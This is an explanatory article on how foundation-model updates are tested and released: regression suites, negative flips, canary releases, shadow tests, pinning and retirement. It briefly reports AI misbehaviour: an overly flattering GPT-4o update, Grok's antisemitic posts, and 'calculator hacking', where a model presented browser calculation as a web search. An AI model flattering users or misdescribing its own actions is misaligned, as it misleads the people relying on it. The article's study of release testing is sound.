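# Staged rollouts, canary releases and version pinning for foundation-model updates

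## How one model update reaches many products

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many products are built. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a common base for other systems. A firm that wants a tool for summarising contracts usually pays to use a model run by a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, rather than training its own. OpenAI (2025) said at its developer conference in October 2025 that 4 million developers had built with its models and that its developer platform was processing 6 billion tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one).

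When a provider updates a model, both improvements and defects can reach every product built on it the same day. Bommasani and colleagues called this reliance of many applications on a few models "homogenization" and warned that it creates single points of failure. Providers change their models and the systems around them often, sometimes several times a month. Staged releases and version pinning are meant to keep a bad change from harming everyone who depends on the model.

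### What produces an answer

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. To produce answers, the provider also needs a serving stack, which is everything between the weights and the answer: the chips, the compiler that turns the model's arithmetic into instructions for those chips, the code that picks each next token, the routing of requests to servers, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and the filters. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs its Claude models on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Each family needs its own optimisations, and each model is so large that Anthropic splits it across tens of chips or more. Identical weights can therefore behave differently on two servers, and customers can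 mistake a fault in the stack for a worse model.

Most products reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The contract tool sends the provider a model name, instructions, the text of the contract and perhaps settings, such as how much reasoning the model should do. The developer chooses the name, instructions and settings. The provider's servers send text back.

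In a chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude, the provider makes those choices because it owns both the app and the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps place a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic sometimes revises that prompt without affecting the API. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, calls the API and sets a default level of reasoning effort for its requests. If Anthropic changes that default, Claude Code's behavior changes but other firms' products are unaffected.

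### Who can test, delay or refuse a change

Suppose a provider retrains the model behind the contract tool. The new version writes better summaries on average but tends to leave out clause numbers, which the tool's users need.

The provider has the most power over this change because it can test the new version, hold it back or abandon it. In 2025, Anthropic said it usually ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and had engineers spot-check the model, before deploying it to small groups. These steps might not include testing the model on a contract with numbered clauses.

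Many customers buy access through a cloud platform instead of directly from the provider. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both offer Claude, and Bedrock has also offered OpenAI models since 1 June 2026, with a selection that varies by region. A platform can test a new model and decide not to list it, or list it late. It has less control over changes to a model it already lists, and how much depends on who runs the servers. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Buying through a platform happened to give those customers some protection, but the fix reached Bedrock two days after Anthropic had finished rolling it out on its own platform and on Vertex AI.

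The developer of the contract tool is the first party in the chain likely to notice the missing clause numbers. In its migration guidance, OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. FINOS, a foundation for open-source work in finance, goes further and lists what a customer's contract with its supplier should include: version numbers, release notes, notice of changes, and the right to stay on the old version until the customer has finished migrating. Whether the developer can delay an update depends on the kind of update and on how the product names the model. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so a developer can refuse an update permanently only by leaving the provider.

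The lawyer who uses the contract tool has almost no say and may not know which model it runs on. Users of the providers' own products have little more say. After Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026, users of that tool could raise it again, but Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, could not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that most Claude Code users stayed on the lower setting, even though the company added several notices to tell them that they could change it.

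### Four kinds of update

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different version without the customer changing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 13 January 2026 the company moved the names gpt-realtime-mini and gpt-audio-mini to versions dated 15 December 2025. Products that used the short names got different models that day, though developers could still call the earlier versions by their dated names. Another alias, chat-latest, follows whatever model ChatGPT is using, and OpenAI moved it again on 24 November 2026. The company offers chat-latest for trying out improvements and recommends other models for commercial products.

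Releasing a new model under a new name disrupts existing products least, because nothing changes in a product until its developer edits the model name. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 under its own identifier on 9 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. Editing the name may not be enough, though. GPT-6.2 also changes how one of the fields carrying a developer's instructions is handled, so some products need other code changes as well.

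Changes to the system prompt or settings can alter a model's behaviour considerably without changing its weights. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped reply length. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. The API was unaffected. A far worse case came in July 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt, not the underlying model, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

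The remaining kind is a change to the serving infrastructure. Many such changes are harmless or welcome. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said the weights were unchanged. The routing error of August 2025 also falls into this category, and it shows that a customer can request an exact version, receive those weights and still get worse answers.

Customers can always see a new model name, and they can normally learn from the provider's changelog that an alias has moved. Prompts and settings are partly visible. API customers write their own, while users of the Claude apps can read the version of the core prompt that Anthropic publishes for some chats with web search off, but not the versions it uses in other chats. Infrastructure changes are the hardest to see. OpenAI and Microsoft, for its own cloud, both document a field called system_fingerprint,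 which identifies the backend configuration behind a response. Customers can tell from a new fingerprint that something has changed, but not whether the answers are now worse. Providers sometimes announce a repair afterwards. For example, on 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had been degrading how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

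Outsiders have tried to close this gap by measurement. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (one model at one provider's address) every hour for more than four months. They requested a single token each time and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over many requests and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. They found likely changes at several providers, including nine across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and two across four endpoints at Microsoft's Azure. The test detects changes to either the weights or the servers but cannot distinguish between them.

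It also needs the provider to release the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied when the temperature, the setting for randomness, is at its minimum, because even a tiny change to the model is then enough to alter which one it outputs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts neither a custom temperature nor a request for probabilities, so it lacks the controls that the two methods rely on. For most customers, then, the practical way to notice a silent change is to keep testing their own product.

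### Independent faults and one shared fault

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail together because they share one cause. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking on any given day. If each product has its own separate faults, some can break while others keep working. If all 1,000 run on one model and the only fault is in that model, they either all work or all fail.

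| | 1,000 independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of products broken per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which nothing is broken | 37% | 99.9% |
| A day with ten or more products broken | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 2.7 years |
| Products broken on such a day | Almost always ten or eleven | 1,000 |

The average is the same, so a customer who looks only at the reliability of its own product cannot tell the two cases apart. (The 37% is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times.) The cases differ in what people can do when a product fails. A lawyer whose contract tool breaks can use a rival's, but if the rival runs on the same model, she has no working alternative, and every firm is asking the same provider for help at the same time.

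Real cases fall between the two columns, because products use a model in different ways and a fault may not affect every request. During the routing error of August 2025, about 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A shared cause can therefore produce scattered and contradictory complaints, which make it harder to recognise that the cause is shared.

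Common-mode failure can come from a bad update or from a weakness that every version of a model already has, such as a bias from the training data or an undiscovered security hole. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that if many AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, run on a few similar models, they will share failure modes, vulnerabilities and biases. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) raises the same worry about whole fields that build on one or a few models. If an update introduces the fault, the provider can slow the update's spread or return to a sound older version. Neither remedy works for a latent flaw, because every version has it and everyone is already exposed.

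An update can expose customers to an older bug. In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed better code for choosing the next token and removed an older workaround that seemed no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the compiler for Google's chips that sometimes made the system discard the most likely token. Because the update had exposed customers to the bug, Anthropic could still protect them by rolling the update back.

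### The practices that contain an update

These practices follow a fairly fixed order. Before release, the provider runs a regression suite, a stored set of test cases, on the old and new versions to find regressions, which are tasks the old version handled acceptably and the new one does not. It then makes a canary release, serving the new version to a small share of real traffic to decide whether to go on. If the results look sound, it raises that share in steps (a traffic ramp), often with a fixed wait, or soak period, so that slow problems have time to appear. Customers can protect themselves by pinning, which means calling a snapshot, a fixed and separately named version, instead of an alias that moves to newer versions. Finally, the provider deprecates the old version by announcing that it will be withdrawn, and sets a retirement date, after which it stops serving that version.

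Consumer chat products often change for everyone at once, with no older version for users to fall back on, even though the provider controls both the model and the app and could release every change gradually. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Pinning lets each customer move to a new model after finishing its own tests, so 1,000 products do not all change on the same day. But providers eventually retire the pinned snapshots. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and every product still calling either model then will lose it at the same time.

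## How regression suites test an update before release

The contract tool's missing clause numbers are a regression, even if the new summaries are better in every other way. A negative flip is a test case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Providers and customers can look for negative flips by running a regression suite on both versions before they switch.

### A higher average can hide regressions

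Suppose the old version is right on 80% of the cases in a suite and the new version is right on 85%. The results might break down like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74% | 6% | 80% |
| Old version wrong | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The average rose by 5 points because the new version fixed 11% of the cases and broke 6%. A customer whose requests all resemble the broken 6% sees only worse results. The two averages are compatible with any share of negative flips from zero to 15%, so nobody could have worked out the 6% from them alone.

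Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of flips by all cases, which gives 6% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases the old version got right, which gives 7.5%.

Real updates follow the same pattern. When Echterhoff and colleagues replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, two open models from Meta, accuracy on a multiple-choice language test rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested newer models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times, covering graduate-level knowledge, hard mathematics and instruction following. Across three upgrades and three benchmarks, the average score rose in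 six of the nine comparisons. In those six, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still made many mistakes, so the share could be lower for easy, routine work.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

Developers can rarely test a language model the way they test ordinary software, by giving it a fixed input and checking for one expected output. A function that adds sales tax to a price, by contrast, should return the same number every time, so a single failed test points to a bug.

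One difficulty is that two good answers can be worded differently, so a test has to check properties of the answer, such as whether a contract summary includes every clause number. The result can depend on how strict the check is. Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following answers with a strict checker and with a loose one that tolerates differences in surface formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. That upgrade could break a product that passes answers to another program, even though people reading the answers might not notice a change.

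Outputs also vary between runs because a model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Developers used to reduce this variation by setting the temperature to its minimum, though some variation remained. The three models that Xu and Wu tested do not accept a temperature setting.

A prompt that developers have adjusted to suit one model may work less well with the next. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), first posted in 2023, showed this in an early case study of toxicity detection. Five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation, released between March 2022 and September 2023, labelled 1,000 comments from a public commenting platform and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic. The study used four prompts: a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed description of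 toxicity, and a short instruction with two worked examples. It treated each pair of models as a possible update, which gave ten updates to compare.

Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, usually by more than 5%. More than half of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others. On the public comments, the detailed prompt was best for the first four models, but on the newest it scored 8.7 points below the prompt with examples. But accuracy was a weak measure for this dataset. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, a measure that penalises this shortcut.

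*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, moved a question-answering service that handled 5.3 million chats a month off Claude 3 Haiku. For one candidate replacement, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the team rewrote the prompt by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the old prompt. The format of the answers caused more trouble. Two open-weight OpenAI models could not reliably produce the XML, a structured text format, that the product required. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples to the prompt.

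Reading thousands of answers is slow, so developers often use another model to grade them. Casey and colleagues had three people judge a sample of answers and compared their verdicts with those of several automatic graders. On the company's own questions, the best grader passed about 90% of the answers that people judged correct, but also about 38% of those they judged wrong. With such a grader, a real fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would look like a fall from 85% to 80%. The team therefore estimated each grader's error rates and used them to correct the comparison.

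Graders have versions too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that models' judgements of whether a document is relevant to a search also regress when a newer model replaces the grader. A developer should therefore keep the grader fixed while comparing two versions of a product's model, which is possible only until the provider retires the grader. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, which Verint used as its grader, on 15 June 2026, according to Kim's list of retirements in *When the Model Retires* (2026).

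### Building a suite step by step

The most useful test cases come from real requests, with private details removed. A random sample will miss some rare requests. If one type makes up 1% of traffic, a sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of including none of it, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Developers therefore add past failures by hand, along with rare requests where a mistake would be serious.

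Running each test case several times helps developers distinguish regressions from chance variation. Suppose both versions pass a case 90% of the time. If the developer runs each version once, there is a 9% chance of a negative flip, in which the old version passes and the new one fails, although nothing has changed. If the new version instead passes only half the time, a single run of each version has a 45% chance of showing the flip, so the developer is more likely to miss this serious regression than to see it.

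Xu and Wu measured how much single runs miss by drawing one of the 50 runs at random for each question and model. The single runs showed a flip from right to wrong in 87 of the 202 cases that had reliably regressed. They also showed 88 such flips in cases that had not reliably regressed, including eight on questions that had reliably improved. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found that single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes in smaller open models, and it recommends at least three runs per case.

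Running a test case three times on each version can suggest a regression but can't confirm one. Suppose the old version passes all three runs and the new version fails all three. Even if the update had changed nothing, three passes and three failures would fall this way, with all the passes on one version and all the failures on the other, one time in ten. A developer can save money by running every case three times and then repeating only the suspicious ones. The decision should rest on the new runs alone, since some cases looked suspicious only by chance.

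Both versions should answer the same cases so that the developer can see which results changed, not just how many cases passed. In the 80%-to-85% example, a suite of 100 cases would contain 11 gains (cases only the new version passed) and 6 losses (cases only the old version passed). If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck. With 1,000 cases, a split at least as uneven as 110 to 60 would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. That would be convincing evidence of an overall improvement, but the developer would still need to review the 60 losses.

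A developer needs to decide in advance how much change to accept. Xu and Wu counted a question as regressed only if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. They checked this rule by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times, so that any remaining difference between versions was due to chance. The rule flagged no questions in at least 95% of the shuffles.

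A small suite can rarely prove that an update is harmful, so a developer who accepts every update not proven harmful will accept nearly all of them. Verint instead required evidence that the new model was good enough. On Verint's own questions, Google's Gemma 3 27B seemed slightly more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, but the team rejected it because the plausible range ran from about 5 points worse to 6 points better. For the worst errors, such as inventing a clause, a developer might accept no failures, but 50 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

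Negative flips matter more when they affect the same people. If the contract tool's suite has 1,000 cases and all 60 negative flips are on leases, a firm that handles only leases may find the tool useless. Developers therefore report results separately for each slice, a group of cases that share a use or feature. In the GitHub discussions that Ma and colleagues studied, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. A slice needs enough cases for its result to be reliable. In Xu and Wu's results, the military science score dropped by 27.5 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but that slice had only four questions.

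Developers often do not know in advance which slices to look at. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, built mostly at Adobe, that shows old and new outputs side by side and uses a model to describe how they differ and point out examples. The researchers tested it with 12 people experienced in writing prompts. In one task, each person had 15 minutes for each set to find planted errors in two models' outputs, both with RETAIN and with a spreadsheet. Participants found 165 errors with RETAIN and 86 with the spreadsheet.

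In the other task, participants had 15 minutes to adapt a summarising prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Those using RETAIN tried an average of 4.55 versions of the prompt, compared with 2.6 for those using an ordinary programming notebook. Their summaries also scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to reference texts, 0.704 against 0.625. The study was small and short, and the researchers were testing their own tool. In a separate test on artificial data, the component that locates examples of a given error found only 38% of them, so people still had to read the outputs.

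### Training an update to keep old answers

A suite finds negative flips after training, but a developer can also try to train them away. Echterhoff and colleagues proposed a method for developers who adapt an open model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. After a new base model arrives, the developer trains a new adapter and then continues training it with both the old and the new task model as guides. For each token in the training text, the method minimises

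*m* × *D*(old, trained) + (1 − *m*) × *D*(new, trained)

where *D* measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from a guide's. The value of *m* is 1 when the trained model's most likely token is wrong and 0 when it is right. The training therefore pulls the model towards its predecessor only where it is making mistakes.

For the Llama update described above, the method cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Some of the reduction may come from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to flip. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. In one update of Microsoft's small Phi models, it reduced flips on a mathematics test by only 2% and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

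The training also requires both models' output probabilities and the ability to train extra weights for the new model, which customers of a closed API do not normally have. A provider could use a similar method, but it would have to decide which of the old model's behaviors to keep when thousands of products use the model.

Later research has often taken the new model as given and looked for better ways to test it or work around its faults. Sheng and Lu tried to predict individual flips in six updates of open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' probabilities. No signal worked best for every task and update. They also sketched a fallback that sends risky requests to the old model, which works only while that model is available. Their signals depend on model internals that closed APIs do not expose, so most customers still have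 to run the tests.

### The provider's suite and the customer's own

A provider can run far more tests than a customer can, but it cannot include every customer's cases. Many of those cases are confidential, and what counts as acceptable differs between products. For example, clause numbers are essential to the contract tool but might be clutter in a chatbot. A provider's tests can also be too narrow for its own products, as Anthropic's were when it tested the reply-length cap for Claude Code in April 2026.

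The customer's suite can contain exactly the requests that matter to its product, but the customer cannot test a version before the provider offers it. When a new model has a new name, the customer can compare both versions until the provider retires the old one. If the provider moves an alias or changes the serving stack, the customer may only be able to test afterwards. For these cases, the customer needs saved answers from before the change and a schedule for rerunning the suite even without an announcement.

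Few open-source projects seem to test this way. Kim collected 5,139 code changes from GitHub that appeared to replace a deprecated or retired model. Only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of testing code. These figures understate testing to some extent because developers can run a suite without mentioning it. Private companies may also be more careful.

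GitLab, which sells a software development platform, publishes its procedure in *Model Migration Process*. When a provider announces a model's retirement, a central AI team lists the affected features and sets a deadline two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff. That team evaluates possible replacements and checks that GitLab's infrastructure supports them. The team behind each feature then tests it with the candidates and adjusts its prompts. Prompts have their own version numbers, so a new prompt can be released together with the model it was written for.

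GitLab's teams put the new model behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that lets them turn it on for a small percentage of users and off again if something goes wrong. GitLab allows one or two weeks for a simple update from the same provider and one to two months for a complex migration. For its code-completion feature, GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* requires a trial by all staff before the general release and allows selected customers to stay on the old model. GitLab's customers also have to deal with model changes, and the company warns them that these may come with no notice beyond an update to its documentation.

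Building the suite takes time but speeds up later migrations. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first migration at Tursio, a software company, took a couple of months. The team then developed a routine that reduced the work to a couple of weeks. They run migration tests on the new model, repair the prompts that fail and repeat this until every test passes. They then run regression tests on the current workload and add any new failures to the migration set.

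OpenAI offered a hosted product called Evals, which stored customers' test cases and results and ran the graders. OpenAI describes evaluations as "an essential component to building reliable applications", especially when developers upgrade models, but it announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close Evals. According to its *Deprecations* page, existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. That was 11 days before the planned retirement of GPT-5 and o3, when many customers would need to test replacements.

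OpenAI told customers to move to Promptfoo, a testing tool with an open-source version. OpenAI had announced in March 2026 that it would buy the company behind the tool, as Techzine reported in *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. Developers define their Promptfoo tests in a file that they can keep beside the product's code, and can run the tests automatically whenever the code changes. OpenAI's migration guide describes this arrangement as more portable. On OpenAI's developer forum, a customer called cboisen wrote in *Deprecation notice* that they could not find the export button mentioned in the guide. The day before the scheduled shutdown, Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) reported a developer's advice to copy test cases and grading criteria out of the platform before it closed.

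### A change of tone that no test measures

Suppose the contract tool's new model is more cheerful than the old one. It describes a harsh penalty clause as "nothing unusual" and ends each summary with a reassuring remark. The clause numbers and dates are correct and the length is fine, so every stored test passes. If lawyers found the old tone acceptable and cannot use the new one, this is a regression, but it produces no negative flips in the suite because none of the cases scores tone.

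Such gaps are common because developers rarely write down everything they expect. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice and product descriptions. They wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements, then measured how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met each one. When a prompt left a requirement out, the model's success in meeting it fell by more than 20% between versions in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

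Stating every requirement in the prompt is a poor remedy. Yang and colleagues found that performance could drop by 19% as they added requirements, because the models struggled to follow them all. A suite avoids this problem because a developer can test for a sober tone without mentioning it in the prompt, but the developer has to think of tone first. Verint's style check searched for phrases such as "according to", which the team knew were a problem from earlier versions, so it would not have caught the cheerful summaries.

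An open-ended comparison is more likely to catch a change in tone. The developer can give lawyers unlabeled pairs of old and new summaries and ask what differs and which they would send to a client. A tool like RETAIN can suggest differences to look for, but a person must still decide whether they matter. Even this can fail if the change is slight in any one answer and becomes tiresome only after weeks of use. OpenAI's offline tests did not prevent the release of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Once users complain about a new tone, the developer can add their examples to the suite and test every later update for it.

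## What a canary release can detect

Some faults appear only when a new version answers real users, who send requests that nobody thought to include in the regression suite. A canary release lets the provider look for these faults while few users are exposed to them. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds before it affected people.

### How canary releases work in ordinary software

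Web companies used canary releases before they served language models. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running reliable services, defines the practice as changing only part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result before deciding whether to continue. The changed part is the canary, and the rest is the control.

The chapter gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. On 5% of traffic, the release raises the overall failure rate by only 1 percentage point. That limits the harm but makes the fault easy to overlook in the overall figures. Engineers therefore need separate figures for each version, and they need to compare the versions over the same period because people may use a service differently on a Sunday than on a Monday.

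Google recommends choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that closely track what users experience, such as failed requests and slow responses. Memory use is less useful because it can rise without affecting users, and engineers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the canary.

Two published systems automate the decision. One is Kayenta, a tool from Netflix and Google that Kaul and Phillips describe in *Introducing Kayenta*. It compares the canary with a newly started copy of the old version, because a server that has just started can behave differently from one that has run for weeks. Kayenta gives the canary a score from 0 to 100 and, depending on the score, can continue the rollout, undo it or refer the decision to a person.

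*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built for its Azure cloud. Azure has hundreds of rollouts every day, so Gandalf must also identify which one caused a given fault. Over eight months in 2018, it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. About 92% of its alarms for these updates were correct, and no bad update of this type caused a serious outage.

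Gandalf monitors crashes, reboots and failed calls, which computers record automatically. These signals would miss a contract summary that leaves out the clause numbers, because it arrives on time and without an error code. To run a useful canary for a language model, the provider also needs a way to judge whether the answers are good.

A canary release should keep each conversation on one version. Google warns that a canary's response can change the user's next request, which may then go to the control. In a chat, the model's input also includes its earlier answers, so if a conversation switches versions, one version's answers can affect the other's.

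### Shadow tests, A/B tests and closed previews

In a shadow test, which Google calls traffic teeing, the new version answers copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. The new version's mistakes can't mislead users, but the provider also doesn't learn how users would react to its answers, such as how they would rate them, whether they would ask follow-up questions or whether they would return the next day. If the model can take actions, such as sending emails or charging cards, the provider has to prevent the new version from taking them during the test.

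OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method close to a shadow test. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the last reply, and has the candidate model write a new reply. Automatic graders then check the new replies for misbehaviour. OpenAI studied the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

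In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a test set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Its worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

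Product teams run A/B tests to choose between two versions, splitting users between them to learn which one they prefer or use more. A canary works in much the same way, and Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", but engineers run a canary to find faults and stop the release if they find any. A version with a serious fault can still win an A/B test if users like the fault or rarely encounter it.

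A closed preview gives the new version to invited users or volunteers. They may report problems in useful detail, but they are not typical users, because they know they are testing something and may be more experienced than most customers. A preview with few reported problems is therefore weak evidence that a full release would go well.

### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new version gives more bad answers than the old one. It sends the same number of conversations to each version and compares the rates. The number of conversations needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

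*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, proposed this rule for planning drug trials. It applies to a test with 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

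Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains where the 16 comes from. The measured difference between two rates has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To keep false alarms at 5%, the provider reacts only when the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To be detected 80% of the time, a real difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7.

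If bad answers rise from 2% to 2.5%, *p* is 0.0225 and *d* is 0.005, so each arm needs about 14,000 conversations. The table also shows how long this would take for a service that handles a million conversations a day and puts 1% of them in each arm.

| Old rate of bad answers | New rate | Conversations per arm | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 14,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 2.4 |
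| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 | 24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 240 |

In the last row, the provider would expect only 24 bad answers from the old version and 48 from the new one. Using all the remaining traffic as the control would roughly halve the number of conversations the canary needs, but the trial would still take months and would miss a real doubling one time in five. For 90% power, Lehr replaces the 16 with 21, which raises the figure in the first row from 14,000 to about 18,500.

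The formula assumes that conversations are independent and that the provider can recognise every bad answer. Several conversations from one user provide less evidence than the same number from different users. Grading errors can weaken the test much more. Suppose an automatic grader catches every bad answer but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good ones. If the true rate of bad answers doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the rate of flagged answers rises only from about 101 to 102 in 100,000. Detecting that change would take about 160 million conversations per arm.

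A fault can also be common in one product but barely change the provider's overall rate. Suppose the contract tool accounts for 0.1% of traffic and an update raises its rate of bad summaries from 2% to 52%. If every other product stays at 2%, the overall rate rises only to 2.05%, and the provider needs about 1.3 million conversations per arm to detect the change. If the provider looks at the tool separately, it needs only about 13 of the tool's conversations per arm, which it can expect to find among about 13,000 conversations from all products. But a provider that checks 1,000 customers separately at 5% significance should expect about 50 false alarms, so it needs a stricter threshold, which requires more data.

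A canary may also finish without any cases of a serious fault. By the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing no events is about 5%. After 14,000 clean conversations, the fault could still occur once in about 4,700. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would be more than 200 cases daily. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the provider needs 300,000 conversations without a case.

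### Repeated checks and slow faults

Engineers usually check a canary's results before it ends. If they check five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first difference that passes the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. They can correct for this by using a stricter threshold at each check, about 1.6% for five checks. If a fault could do serious damage, they may reasonably stop early anyway, because a false alarm only delays the release.

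Repeating a failed canary until it passes makes a faulty release more likely to get through. If each attempt has an 80% chance of catching a real fault, the faulty version has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three attempts. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a related risk in the system Google uses to check hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system learns what is normal from past releases, so if engineers keep retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, it eventually treats the anomaly as normal and stops flagging it.

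Some faults appear only after the canary has ended. Gandalf makes quick decisions using data from the hour before and the hour after each update, because most of Azure's catastrophic failures appear within an hour of an update. It also runs a slower analysis over 30 days. One fault it caught took more than 32 hours to become detectable.

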